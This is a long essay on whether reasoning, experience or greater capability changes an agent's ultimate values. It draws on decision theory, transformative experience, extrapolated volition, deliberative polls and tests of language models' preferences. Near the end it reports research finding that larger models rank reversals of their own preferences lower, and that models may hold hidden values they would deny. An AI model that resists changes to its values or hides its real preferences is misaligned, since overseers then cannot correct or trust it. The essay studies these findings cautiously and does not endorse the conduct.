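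Perhaps every rational agent already wants to do whatever it has reason to do, so a new belief about reasons would be enough to move it. Williams answers that this only postpones the problem, because we still have to explain what someone comes to believe when he believes he has such a reason. Anyone who hopes to show that reasoning changes ultimate criteria also faces a different difficulty. If the minister has always wanted above all to do what is right, her most basic criterion stayed the same, and she only learned what it involves from her discovery about rivers, much as the voter learned about mosquitoes from the survey.

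### If wanting something were believing it good

A bolder view is that valuing something is just believing that it is good, so no separate desire is needed. People's criteria would then change whenever their beliefs about goodness did. The philosopher David Lewis argued in "Desire as Belief" (1988) that a simple version of this view is inconsistent with standard decision theory.

Let D be the proposition that the valley gets a dam, and G the proposition that it would be good for the valley to get one. Suppose for simplicity that things are either good, with a value of 1, or not good, with a value of 0. If the voter wants the dam exactly as much as she believes that it would be good, then

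V(D) = P(G)

Here V(D) is how much she values the dam and P(G) is the probability that she gives to its being good. The equation is supposed to say what wanting is, so it has to go on holding as she learns new things. A short version of the argument shows that it can't:

1. Suppose she learns for certain that the valley will get the dam. By Jeffrey's rule for learning, the dam's new value is the old value of "D and D", which is just D, so the value of the dam stays the same.
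2. The equation holds both before and after the news. Since V(D) hasn't changed, P(G) can't have changed either. News that the dam is coming must therefore never affect her confidence that it would be good.
3. But she could easily learn something that makes this news relevant.

For example, suppose she starts with these probabilities:

| | The dam would be good | The dam would not be good |
|---|---|---|
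| The valley gets the dam | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The valley doesn't get it | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her probability that the dam would be good is 0.6. If she learned that the valley was getting it, the probability would be 0.3/0.5, which is also 0.6, so the equation holds for now. Then a reliable auditor tells her that the planning committee never approves a bad dam. The top right cell becomes 0, and she divides the other three by 0.8 so that they add up to 1. Her probability that the dam would be good is now (0.3 + 0.3)/0.8 = 0.75, and by the equation she should value the dam at 0.75.

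The next day, the committee approves the dam. She is now certain that it is good, because the committee never approves bad ones. Under the equation, its value should now be 1. But its value is still 0.75, because learning that the dam is coming doesn't change how much she values it (the first step). The equation can therefore hold only for people whose beliefs are so limited that they could never learn anything like what the auditor said.

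One reply, from the philosopher Huw Price, is to change the equation. How much she values the dam should match her confidence that it is good on the supposition that the valley gets it:

V(D) = P(G | D)

After the auditor's report, this probability is 0.375/0.375 = 1, so she values the dam at 1 both before and after the committee's announcement, and the contradiction no longer arises.

I think this reply saves the link between wanting and believing but leaves no room for her utilities to change. The new equation works like an ordinary expected utility calculation in which good outcomes always have a utility of 1 and all others always have a utility of 0. Her beliefs about what is good play the same part as her forecasts. She can come to value rivers and stop valuing health only by changing her mind about which outcomes are good. Whether her ultimate criterion has changed depends on whether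 we take it to be "whatever is good" or the particular things she thinks are good.

Lewis's result doesn't rule out looser connections between belief and desire. A belief that rivers are good could cause someone to love them without being identical to that love. The result also doesn't affect Callard's view that valuing involves a belief, a desire and a set of feelings, because she doesn't claim that the desire is always as strong as the belief.

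### Becoming a parent and learning to love music

If reasoning can't give someone a new ultimate criterion, experience might. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul describes experiences that both teach a person what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and change what she cares about.

Paul asks readers to imagine having one chance to become a vampire. All their friends have done it and say that it is wonderful, but that no human could understand why. Readers can't decide by imagining life as a vampire, because they can't know what it is like, and their friends' enthusiasm is hard to interpret, because becoming vampires may have changed what they like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. A woman who doesn't yet have a child can't know what it will be like to love hers, and she may come to care about things that seem unimportant to her now.

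This makes the expected utility formula hard to apply. She needs a utility for each outcome, but she can't work out how good it would be to live as a parent. She also has to choose whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would have later. Paul suggests that she could instead base the decision on whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

A fixed criterion, such as wanting a rich life full of discoveries, explains the future parent's choice quite well, but it explains less well what she values afterwards. Suppose her daughter is ten, and someone offers the mother a far more varied and surprising life if the daughter goes to live with strangers who will neglect her. The mother will also forget that she ever had a child, so grief won't spoil the new life. If she ranked lives by how rich they are, she should accept. Most parents would refuse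 for the daughter's sake, which suggests that a wish for a richer life led them to a criterion that no longer depends on that wish.

A defender of fixed criteria could say that a new mother always ranked futures partly by the welfare of whoever she loved, and that the birth only added a person to the list. That may be true of some parents, but it is less plausible for a woman who didn't like children and expected to care for hers only out of duty. Ammann points out that people don't generally go out of their way to avoid transformative experiences, even though they can't fully anticipate how they will change. If people cared above all about protecting their present criteria, we might expect more of them to avoid these experiences.

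Becoming a parent may change someone's values without any effort on her part. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard is more interested in people who work to acquire a value. Her central example is a student in a music appreciation class who can't yet hear what is good about the symphonies and may have to promise herself a treat to stay awake through them. If she already loved the music, she wouldn't need the class in the same way. But she isn't taking it only for the grade, because she thinks she is missing something in the music.

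Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she doesn't fully have yet. Callard says they rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". The student expects to understand later why she was right to take the class, and she sees her present reasons as a poor version of the ones she will have then. If Callard is right, gaining a new value can be rational even though the old values don't completely justify it.

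A wish for a richer life would explain why the student enrolled. But if that is her whole motive, she should be happy to switch to a painting class as soon as she learns that painting would enrich her life more for the same effort. Callard's student might stay, because she wants to understand music in particular. After a dull term, she may also doubt her own judgement and conclude that she isn't listening well enough, whereas someone who only wants enrichment can conclude that music doesn't enrich her.

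One could replace "a richer life" with something like "appreciating whatever deserves to be appreciated". The student would then stay with the symphonies as long as she believed they deserved it. This fits her case much better, but it would fit nearly any value she might acquire, so it has the same weakness Ammann found in explaining Garry's love of poetry by his desire for pleasure. It also doesn't help her decide what deserves to be appreciated, which she has to learn by listening.

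Williams could describe much of this as deliberation, since he allows imagination to create new desires. But his deliberator can in principle reach the new desire by thinking, while the student has to spend several months with Brahms's music.

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposes a way of treating such changes as discoveries. In his theory of extrapolated volition, when someone asks what is right, she is asking what her present way of making decisions would conclude if it were improved. Arbital lists three directions of improvement:

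- More knowledge. A friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. He would ask for lemonade if he knew that, so one brings him lemonade.
- More arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time.
- More understanding of oneself, and perhaps more self-control. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes believes that he means well. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

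The lemonade example involves only a concrete preference. The man who gives up revenge may also have learned only about its effects, but if he wanted revenge for its own sake, the talk changed one of his ultimate criteria. Yudkowsky's theory doesn't need to treat these two possibilities differently. In both, the way the man made decisions before the talk had already fixed the right answer for him, even though he didn't know it.

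Arbital compares this to counting apples. A person who miscounts six apples on a table can correct herself by counting again, but a pill that makes her see seven doesn't add an apple. Likewise, a pill that would make her want to murder children wouldn't make murder right, because "right" refers to what her actual mind would conclude after improvement, not what the drugged mind would want.

The comparison works only if something distinguishes improvement from damage. Arbital mentions that a rotating pattern of pixels might hack a human brain and change its values, which clearly shouldn't count as a good argument. The theory relies on the person's own standards for telling valid arguments from things that merely change her mind. These standards are a kind of meta-preference, so they can conflict with one another or change.

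Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that most people's minds fix an answer in the way the theory requires. If a robot had "maximise paperclips" written in one part of its program, engineers could easily give it more knowledge and better reasoning and check that this part stayed the same. Humans have no such part, since their beliefs, habits and desires are mixed together. The purpose of idealising a person is to find out what their values are, so we can't require the process to leave those values unchanged. Until it is over, there is no settled list of values to compare the results with.

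Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Should his idealised self read it? He would call the change brainwashing before reading the book, and say afterwards that it had opened his eyes. More knowledge doesn't settle the question, since he can know everything about the book's effects in advance and still not know whether to trust them.

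Carlsmith also imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who knows everything. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light in complicated patterns. It can't explain to him why this is good, except to say that it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether this being has seen something precious or has turned into an alien, and he isn't sure there is an answer.

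A person could use her present attitudes to choose the process, for example by insisting on calm reflection and vivid imagination. But those attitudes may also conflict, and she may later regret her choice. If she uses the process that her idealised self would choose, she first has to know how to idealise herself. Carlsmith compares this to holding a vote on the best voting system and using the best voting system to count it. Requiring only that the process lead her to endorse it is too weak a test, because brainwashing can pass it, as it did with the guru's follower.

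### Convergence and the order of reflection

These problems would matter less if every reasonable way of reflecting led to the same values. Smith hopes that different people would converge. Carlsmith asks whether even one person would reach the same values through different ways of reflecting. This more modest convergence could occur even if different people disagreed. The Tuesday man might reach the same strange values however he reflected, while everyone else reached different ones.

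The order in which a person learns things is the most obvious threat. Suppose the altruist reads the egoist novel and spends a year working at a clinic. If he works at the clinic first, he may become so attached to his patients that the novel seems shallow. If he reads the novel first, he may go to the clinic as an egoist, spend the year looking after his career, and never become attached to anyone. Either way, he has read the same book and worked in the same clinic, and he might end up knowing all the same facts, but his ultimate criteria would be different.

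Yudkowsky's theory could exclude one of these routes if the altruist's own standards did, for example if he thinks that nobody should read persuasive books before getting some experience of life. But if he has no view on this, his present mind doesn't determine which values are the improved ones. Carlsmith notes that real people's values often depend on accidents, such as whom they meet. He sees no strong reason to assume that complete knowledge would remove these differences, since anyone who follows Hume should expect it to leave the choice of ends open.

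Idealised selves may agree about a lot even if they don't fully converge. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to eat as many bricks as possible, or to torture cats. If nearly all of them reject something he is doing now, he has a good reason to stop. Similarly, the voter might find that every version of herself who had lived by both the reservoir and the river would want clean drinking water for the valley, even if those versions disagreed about the dam.

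One commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers an argument for betting that different ways of reflecting lead to the same values. If they do, a person who sticks to her present convictions will miss those values. If they don't, no result is better than any other, so she loses nothing by trying. The commenter replies that this is true only for someone who doesn't have firm convictions yet. A woman who is sure she wants to help other people could lose something she now thinks is worth fighting for and get the more or less arbitrary result of a process she doesn't understand. She might reasonably choose a cautious kind of reflection, which fills in the gaps in her values but leaves her strongest convictions alone.

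Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are best treated as advisers. A friend of his was upset that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend was assuming that he would have to accept this self's values. The friend could instead reject them, along with whatever in him had led to them, and choose to become someone else. If that choice lasted, it would give him an ultimate criterion that reflection alone had not, rather than reveal what he had valued all along.

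## Evidence from people and from AI models

Whether greater capability changes an agent's ultimate criteria is partly an empirical question. In an ideal experiment, researchers would make one agent more capable and compare how it ranked futures before and after. They would also hold its beliefs fixed or measure them separately, for example by offering it choices at stated odds. The available evidence comes from history, opinion polls and tests of AI models, and each provides only part of what this experiment would.

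### Would people from 500 years ago want our future?

Commenters on Ruthenis's *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* imagine putting people from 500 years ago in charge of the galaxy. One commenter thinks these people would ruin it by modern standards, because they were bigoted, warlike and cruel enough to burn cats alive for entertainment. The commenter adds that we would ruin it by their standards too. People who say that human values have lasted tend to cite love, jokes and healthy trees. The commenter objects that these values only seem essential because they lasted, so using them as the test means choosing the test after seeing the result.

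Another commenter thinks most apparent differences in values are different strategies for getting what nearly everyone wants, such as safety, prosperity and happiness. Someone from a million years ago might dislike our policies but be satisfied with our quality of life. A third commenter expects the values of past and present people to converge if they reflect enough. For example, people who enjoyed torturing cats might no longer want to, and any who still did would probably be happy with fake cats.

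One reply to the second commenter is that culture affects what people would do with a galaxy much more than it affects what they eat for breakfast. So people who agree about everyday comforts may still disagree about what to do with enormous power, just as the minister and her neighbours agreed about the dam but not about moving everyone to the city.

Historical records could help separate these views. Suppose a town burned cats because people thought cats helped witches. If the burnings stopped when people stopped believing in witches, they were probably a strategy for staying safe. If people kept burning cats for fun, knowing that the cats suffered, a mistake about witches doesn't explain the burnings. A diary by someone who hated the burnings but knew no more about cats than his neighbours would also suggest that people differed in more than their information.

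The first commenter expects people from the past to drift towards modern norms if they lived among us, especially if they came young, though some might guard against it as the Amish do. Historians could look for a similar drift in the letters of people who migrated between very different societies as children or adults. But a migrant child picks up new beliefs and values together, often without reasoning about either.

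The claim about reflection is the hardest to test. Historians could check whether educated people in separate societies came to agree more as they grew older, but this would cover only a few decades of thought. One participant in the discussion imagines giving people from the past a billion years to work out their true values, and historical records can't show what would happen then.

### What people want after they learn more

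Deliberative polls come closer to an experiment. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, invite some of them to read balanced material and discuss it with one another and with experts, and then survey them again. *Deliberative Distortions* describes the hope that participants will learn which policies to favour "in light of their own values and interests". That hope suggests that information changes which policies people favour but not their values, which organisers can check by measuring both.

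In 2012, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government was deciding how much of the country's electricity should come from nuclear power in 2030. According to Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*, the organisers of a poll telephoned 6,849 voters, and 285 of them later spent a weekend in Tokyo discussing whether the share should be zero, 15%, or 20–25%. Among these 285, support for no nuclear power rose from 32.6% in the telephone survey to 41.1% on arrival and 46.7% after the discussions.

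The participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how much they cared about four considerations when choosing energy sources. The table compares their average ratings with their rating of the option of no nuclear power.

| | Telephone survey | After the discussions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear power | 6.92 | 7.31 | +0.39 |
| Safety | 8.88 | 9.27 | +0.39 |
| Stable supply | 7.66 | 8.05 | +0.39 |
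| Preventing global warming | 7.10 | 6.80 | −0.30 |
| Cost | 6.13 | 6.18 | +0.05 |

The 14-point rise in support seems much larger than the changes in priorities partly because of how the organisers counted supporters. Mikami (2015), in *Public Participation in Decision-Making on Energy Policy*, defines a supporter as someone who rated only one option at 6 or higher. A participant who rated both "none" and "15%" at 7 could therefore become a supporter of "none" just by lowering her rating of "15%" to 4. On the 0–10 scale, the average rating of "none" rose no more than the rating of safety did.

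New priorities don't obviously explain the shift either. Participants came to care more about safety, but their concern for a stable supply, which is usually a reason to keep reactors, rose by the same amount. The four considerations also stayed in the same order in the average ratings. Yasunori Sone, the political scientist who headed the organising committee, thought many participants were still not convinced that nuclear plants were safe, which is a belief about reactors rather than a priority.

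But a rating of how much someone cares about safety can reflect her factual beliefs as well as her criteria. If she learns that reactors are more dangerous than she thought, she may rate safety higher even though she values human lives exactly as before. Some participants may also have decided against nuclear power first and then found it convenient to care less about global warming.

The scale also left little room for concern about safety to grow. The organisers' table, *討論型世論調査 T1参加者・非参加者別集計*, shows that 67% of participants had already given safety a 10 in the telephone survey. Participants averaged 8.88, compared with 8.44 among people who did not attend, so they were not quite typical of the public.

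Fishkin, Luskin and Siu, in *Europolis and the European Wide Public Sphere*, describe a poll of 348 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union. The poll measured participants' knowledge as well as their preferences. Their knowledge of immigration rose by 20.2% and their knowledge of climate change by 9.9%. The share who said that Europe should do everything possible about climate change, even if that hurt the economy, rose from 49% before the discussions to 61% afterwards.

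Someone could change her answer to this question without changing her criteria, if she learned that climate change will do more damage than she thought or that preventing it will cost less. The question still seems to be about criteria, because it makes people say which of two things they would sacrifice. The organisers could have ruled out this ambiguity by stating the consequences, for example by asking whether to accept a given loss of income to prevent a given number of deaths.

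The answers about immigration raise the same problem. The share of participants who thought it important for immigrants to be committed to the receiving country's way of life fell from 69% to 52%, and the share who thought immigration increases crime fell from 48% to 40%. A participant who had wanted immigrants to conform only because she feared crime might have changed her mind about both without changing her criterion. Or she might have come to care more about foreigners after spending a weekend with them. Fishkin and colleagues had not yet fully compared the participants with a control group, so some of the changes may have had other causes, such as the European election campaign.

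People's answers just after a discussion may also reflect what they heard most recently. In 2017, 471 South Koreans deliberated for a month on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, and 59.5% supported finishing them in the end. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, analysed written answers about what the government should do next. Concerns about local people, companies and land came up 189 times, ranking third among six categories, though the study materials had hardly mentioned compensating residents. But an opponent of the reactors had spoken movingly about residents in a presentation just before the final survey.

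Kim and Yim conclude that recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information, influenced participants. In Dietrich and List's terms, the speech may have made a property salient without changing how anyone weighed it. But Kim and Yim don't know what participants would have written if they had not heard the speech. Many answers concerned what to do if the government cancelled the reactors, and compensation for local people is a natural suggestion in that case.

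Lasting changes are easier to see in panel studies, which question the same people over many years. Psychologists can use a questionnaire such as Shalom Schwartz's, which asks people how important they find broad values such as security, tradition and concern for others. A high correlation between two rounds doesn't prove that nobody's values changed. If everyone's rating of tradition rose by 1 point, the correlation would be perfect, because people would still be in the same order. Even a clear change in a person's ratings over ten years would be hard to attribute to what she had learned, because she also ages, changes jobs and perhaps has children in that time.

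### Do more capable AI models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers can put thousands of questions to an AI system more easily than to a voter. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. They showed each model pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. For each pair, they asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the model to reply with only "A" or "B". A model's "preference" here means only its tendency to choose one option over the other.

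Because models don't always give the same answer, the researchers asked repeatedly and in both orders. They then looked for the utilities that best fitted the answers, using this formula:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the standard normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. For example, if x is 1 unit better than y on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these utilities predict a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences are.

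Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Utilities fitted the answers of higher-scoring models better, and those models' preferences contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce them 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers about three options are cycles.

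Models with higher test scores also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. In some cases the model had to work out the odds itself, such as when it compared a party winning an election with individual candidates winning. Across models, the correlation between test score and error in these cases was about −0.68.

These results concern rationality conditions, which a ranking can meet whichever outcomes it puts first. Most of the outcomes are also incomplete, so a model's answer about a national carbon tax, for example, depends partly on the effects it predicts for the tax.

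Another experiment suggests that models rank some things as means to an end. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which either of two starting points could lead to either of two endings. For instance, a good ending might have a 70% chance from one starting point and a 20% chance from the other. If the good ending has a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, the starting points are worth 0.7 and 0.2. The rankings of higher-scoring models fitted this pattern better, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic odds. Two models could therefore start to rank a carbon tax similarly because their forecasts had become more alike.

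### Do more capable models share the same values?

The utilities of higher-scoring models were also more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train their models on much of the same text. Another possible explanation is that weaker models answer less consistently, which would make their utilities look more different than they are. If we treat similarity as a correlation, the standard formula is

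measured similarity = true similarity × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. If the true similarity between any two models is 0.9, two weak models with reliabilities of 0.5 would have a measured similarity of 0.45, while two strong models with reliabilities of 0.9 would have one of 0.81. The strong models would seem to have converged even though their underlying rankings were no more alike. Since Mazeika and colleagues found that weaker models were less consistent, noise may explain part of the convergence.

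Sceptics can also object that the answers depend on how the question is asked. If a model always replies "A", swapping the options and averaging the results makes it seem indifferent between them, though it may not have compared them at all. Averaging is a reasonable way to remove this bias, and Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models were more consistent across versions of the same question. But averaging does not show which version, if any, reveals what a model values.

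Direct and indirect questions can also give different results. Mazeika and colleagues calculate from many separate comparisons that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They say the model may deny valuing people in one country more than those in another if asked outright. They regard the comparisons as evidence of hidden values. But one could also take the model's explicit answer as evidence of its criterion, and the comparisons as evidence of a bias it would correct if it noticed, much as a person might disown her racist instincts.

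More capable models may not be more coherent in every respect. In a test of patience, the researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to sixty months. Larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which people also tend to show. In a simple version, the present value of a sum is the sum divided by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in months and k measures impatience. If k is 0.1, $1,080 in a month is worth about $982, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If the same two sums are due in 12 and 13 months, they are worth about $455 and $470, so the agent plans to wait for the $1,080. A year later, it takes the $1,000 instead. The researchers did not follow any model for a year, and they left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Still, a model that discounts this way would be dynamically inconsistent, like the man who foresees his own addiction.

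Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models prefer to keep their current preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would be reversed, and compared the strength of the original preference with the model's ranking of that future. Larger models tended to rank reversals of strong preferences lower than smaller models did. This fits Bostrom's argument that agents have a reason to preserve their final goals. However, the models only ranked descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

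### Following one model instead of comparing many

Even if all these measurements were perfect, they would compare different models, so they wouldn't show that any one model's values had changed. Developers usually train large and small language models separately, often on different data and with different instructions about how to behave. Similarly, if a survey found that ministers agree about water policy more than first-year students do, it wouldn't show that any student had changed her mind. The ministers might agree more because only people with certain views become ministers.

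One could instead test a single model at several points during its training. But training changes a model's knowledge and preferences together, so if its rankings changed, we wouldn't know whether it had acquired a new criterion because it had become more capable or because training had directly rewarded different answers.

Mazeika and colleagues show that training can deliberately change one model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model answer as people with profiles drawn from United States census data. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the assembly's choices. On test questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Because the training was meant to change the model's preferences and not to make it more capable, the result provides little evidence about whether a capability gain would change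 them.

A better test of reasoning would be to ask the same model the same questions twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once letting it reason at length first. Many newer models can answer either way, and they are far more capable than the ones in *Utility Engineering*, which date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers would also need to repeat the questions that require immediate answers, to see how much the answers vary without extra reasoning.

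The researchers would then have to choose their questions carefully. If a model switched between a carbon tax and a subsidy after longer reasoning, it might only have forecast the policies' effects better. A more informative question would describe two complete futures, one with more healthy people and one with a wild river, and offer gambles between them at stated odds. If the model consistently accepted different odds after reasoning, better forecasting would not explain the change. The researchers would still have to find out whether the model had adopted a new criterion or only applied its old one more carefully.
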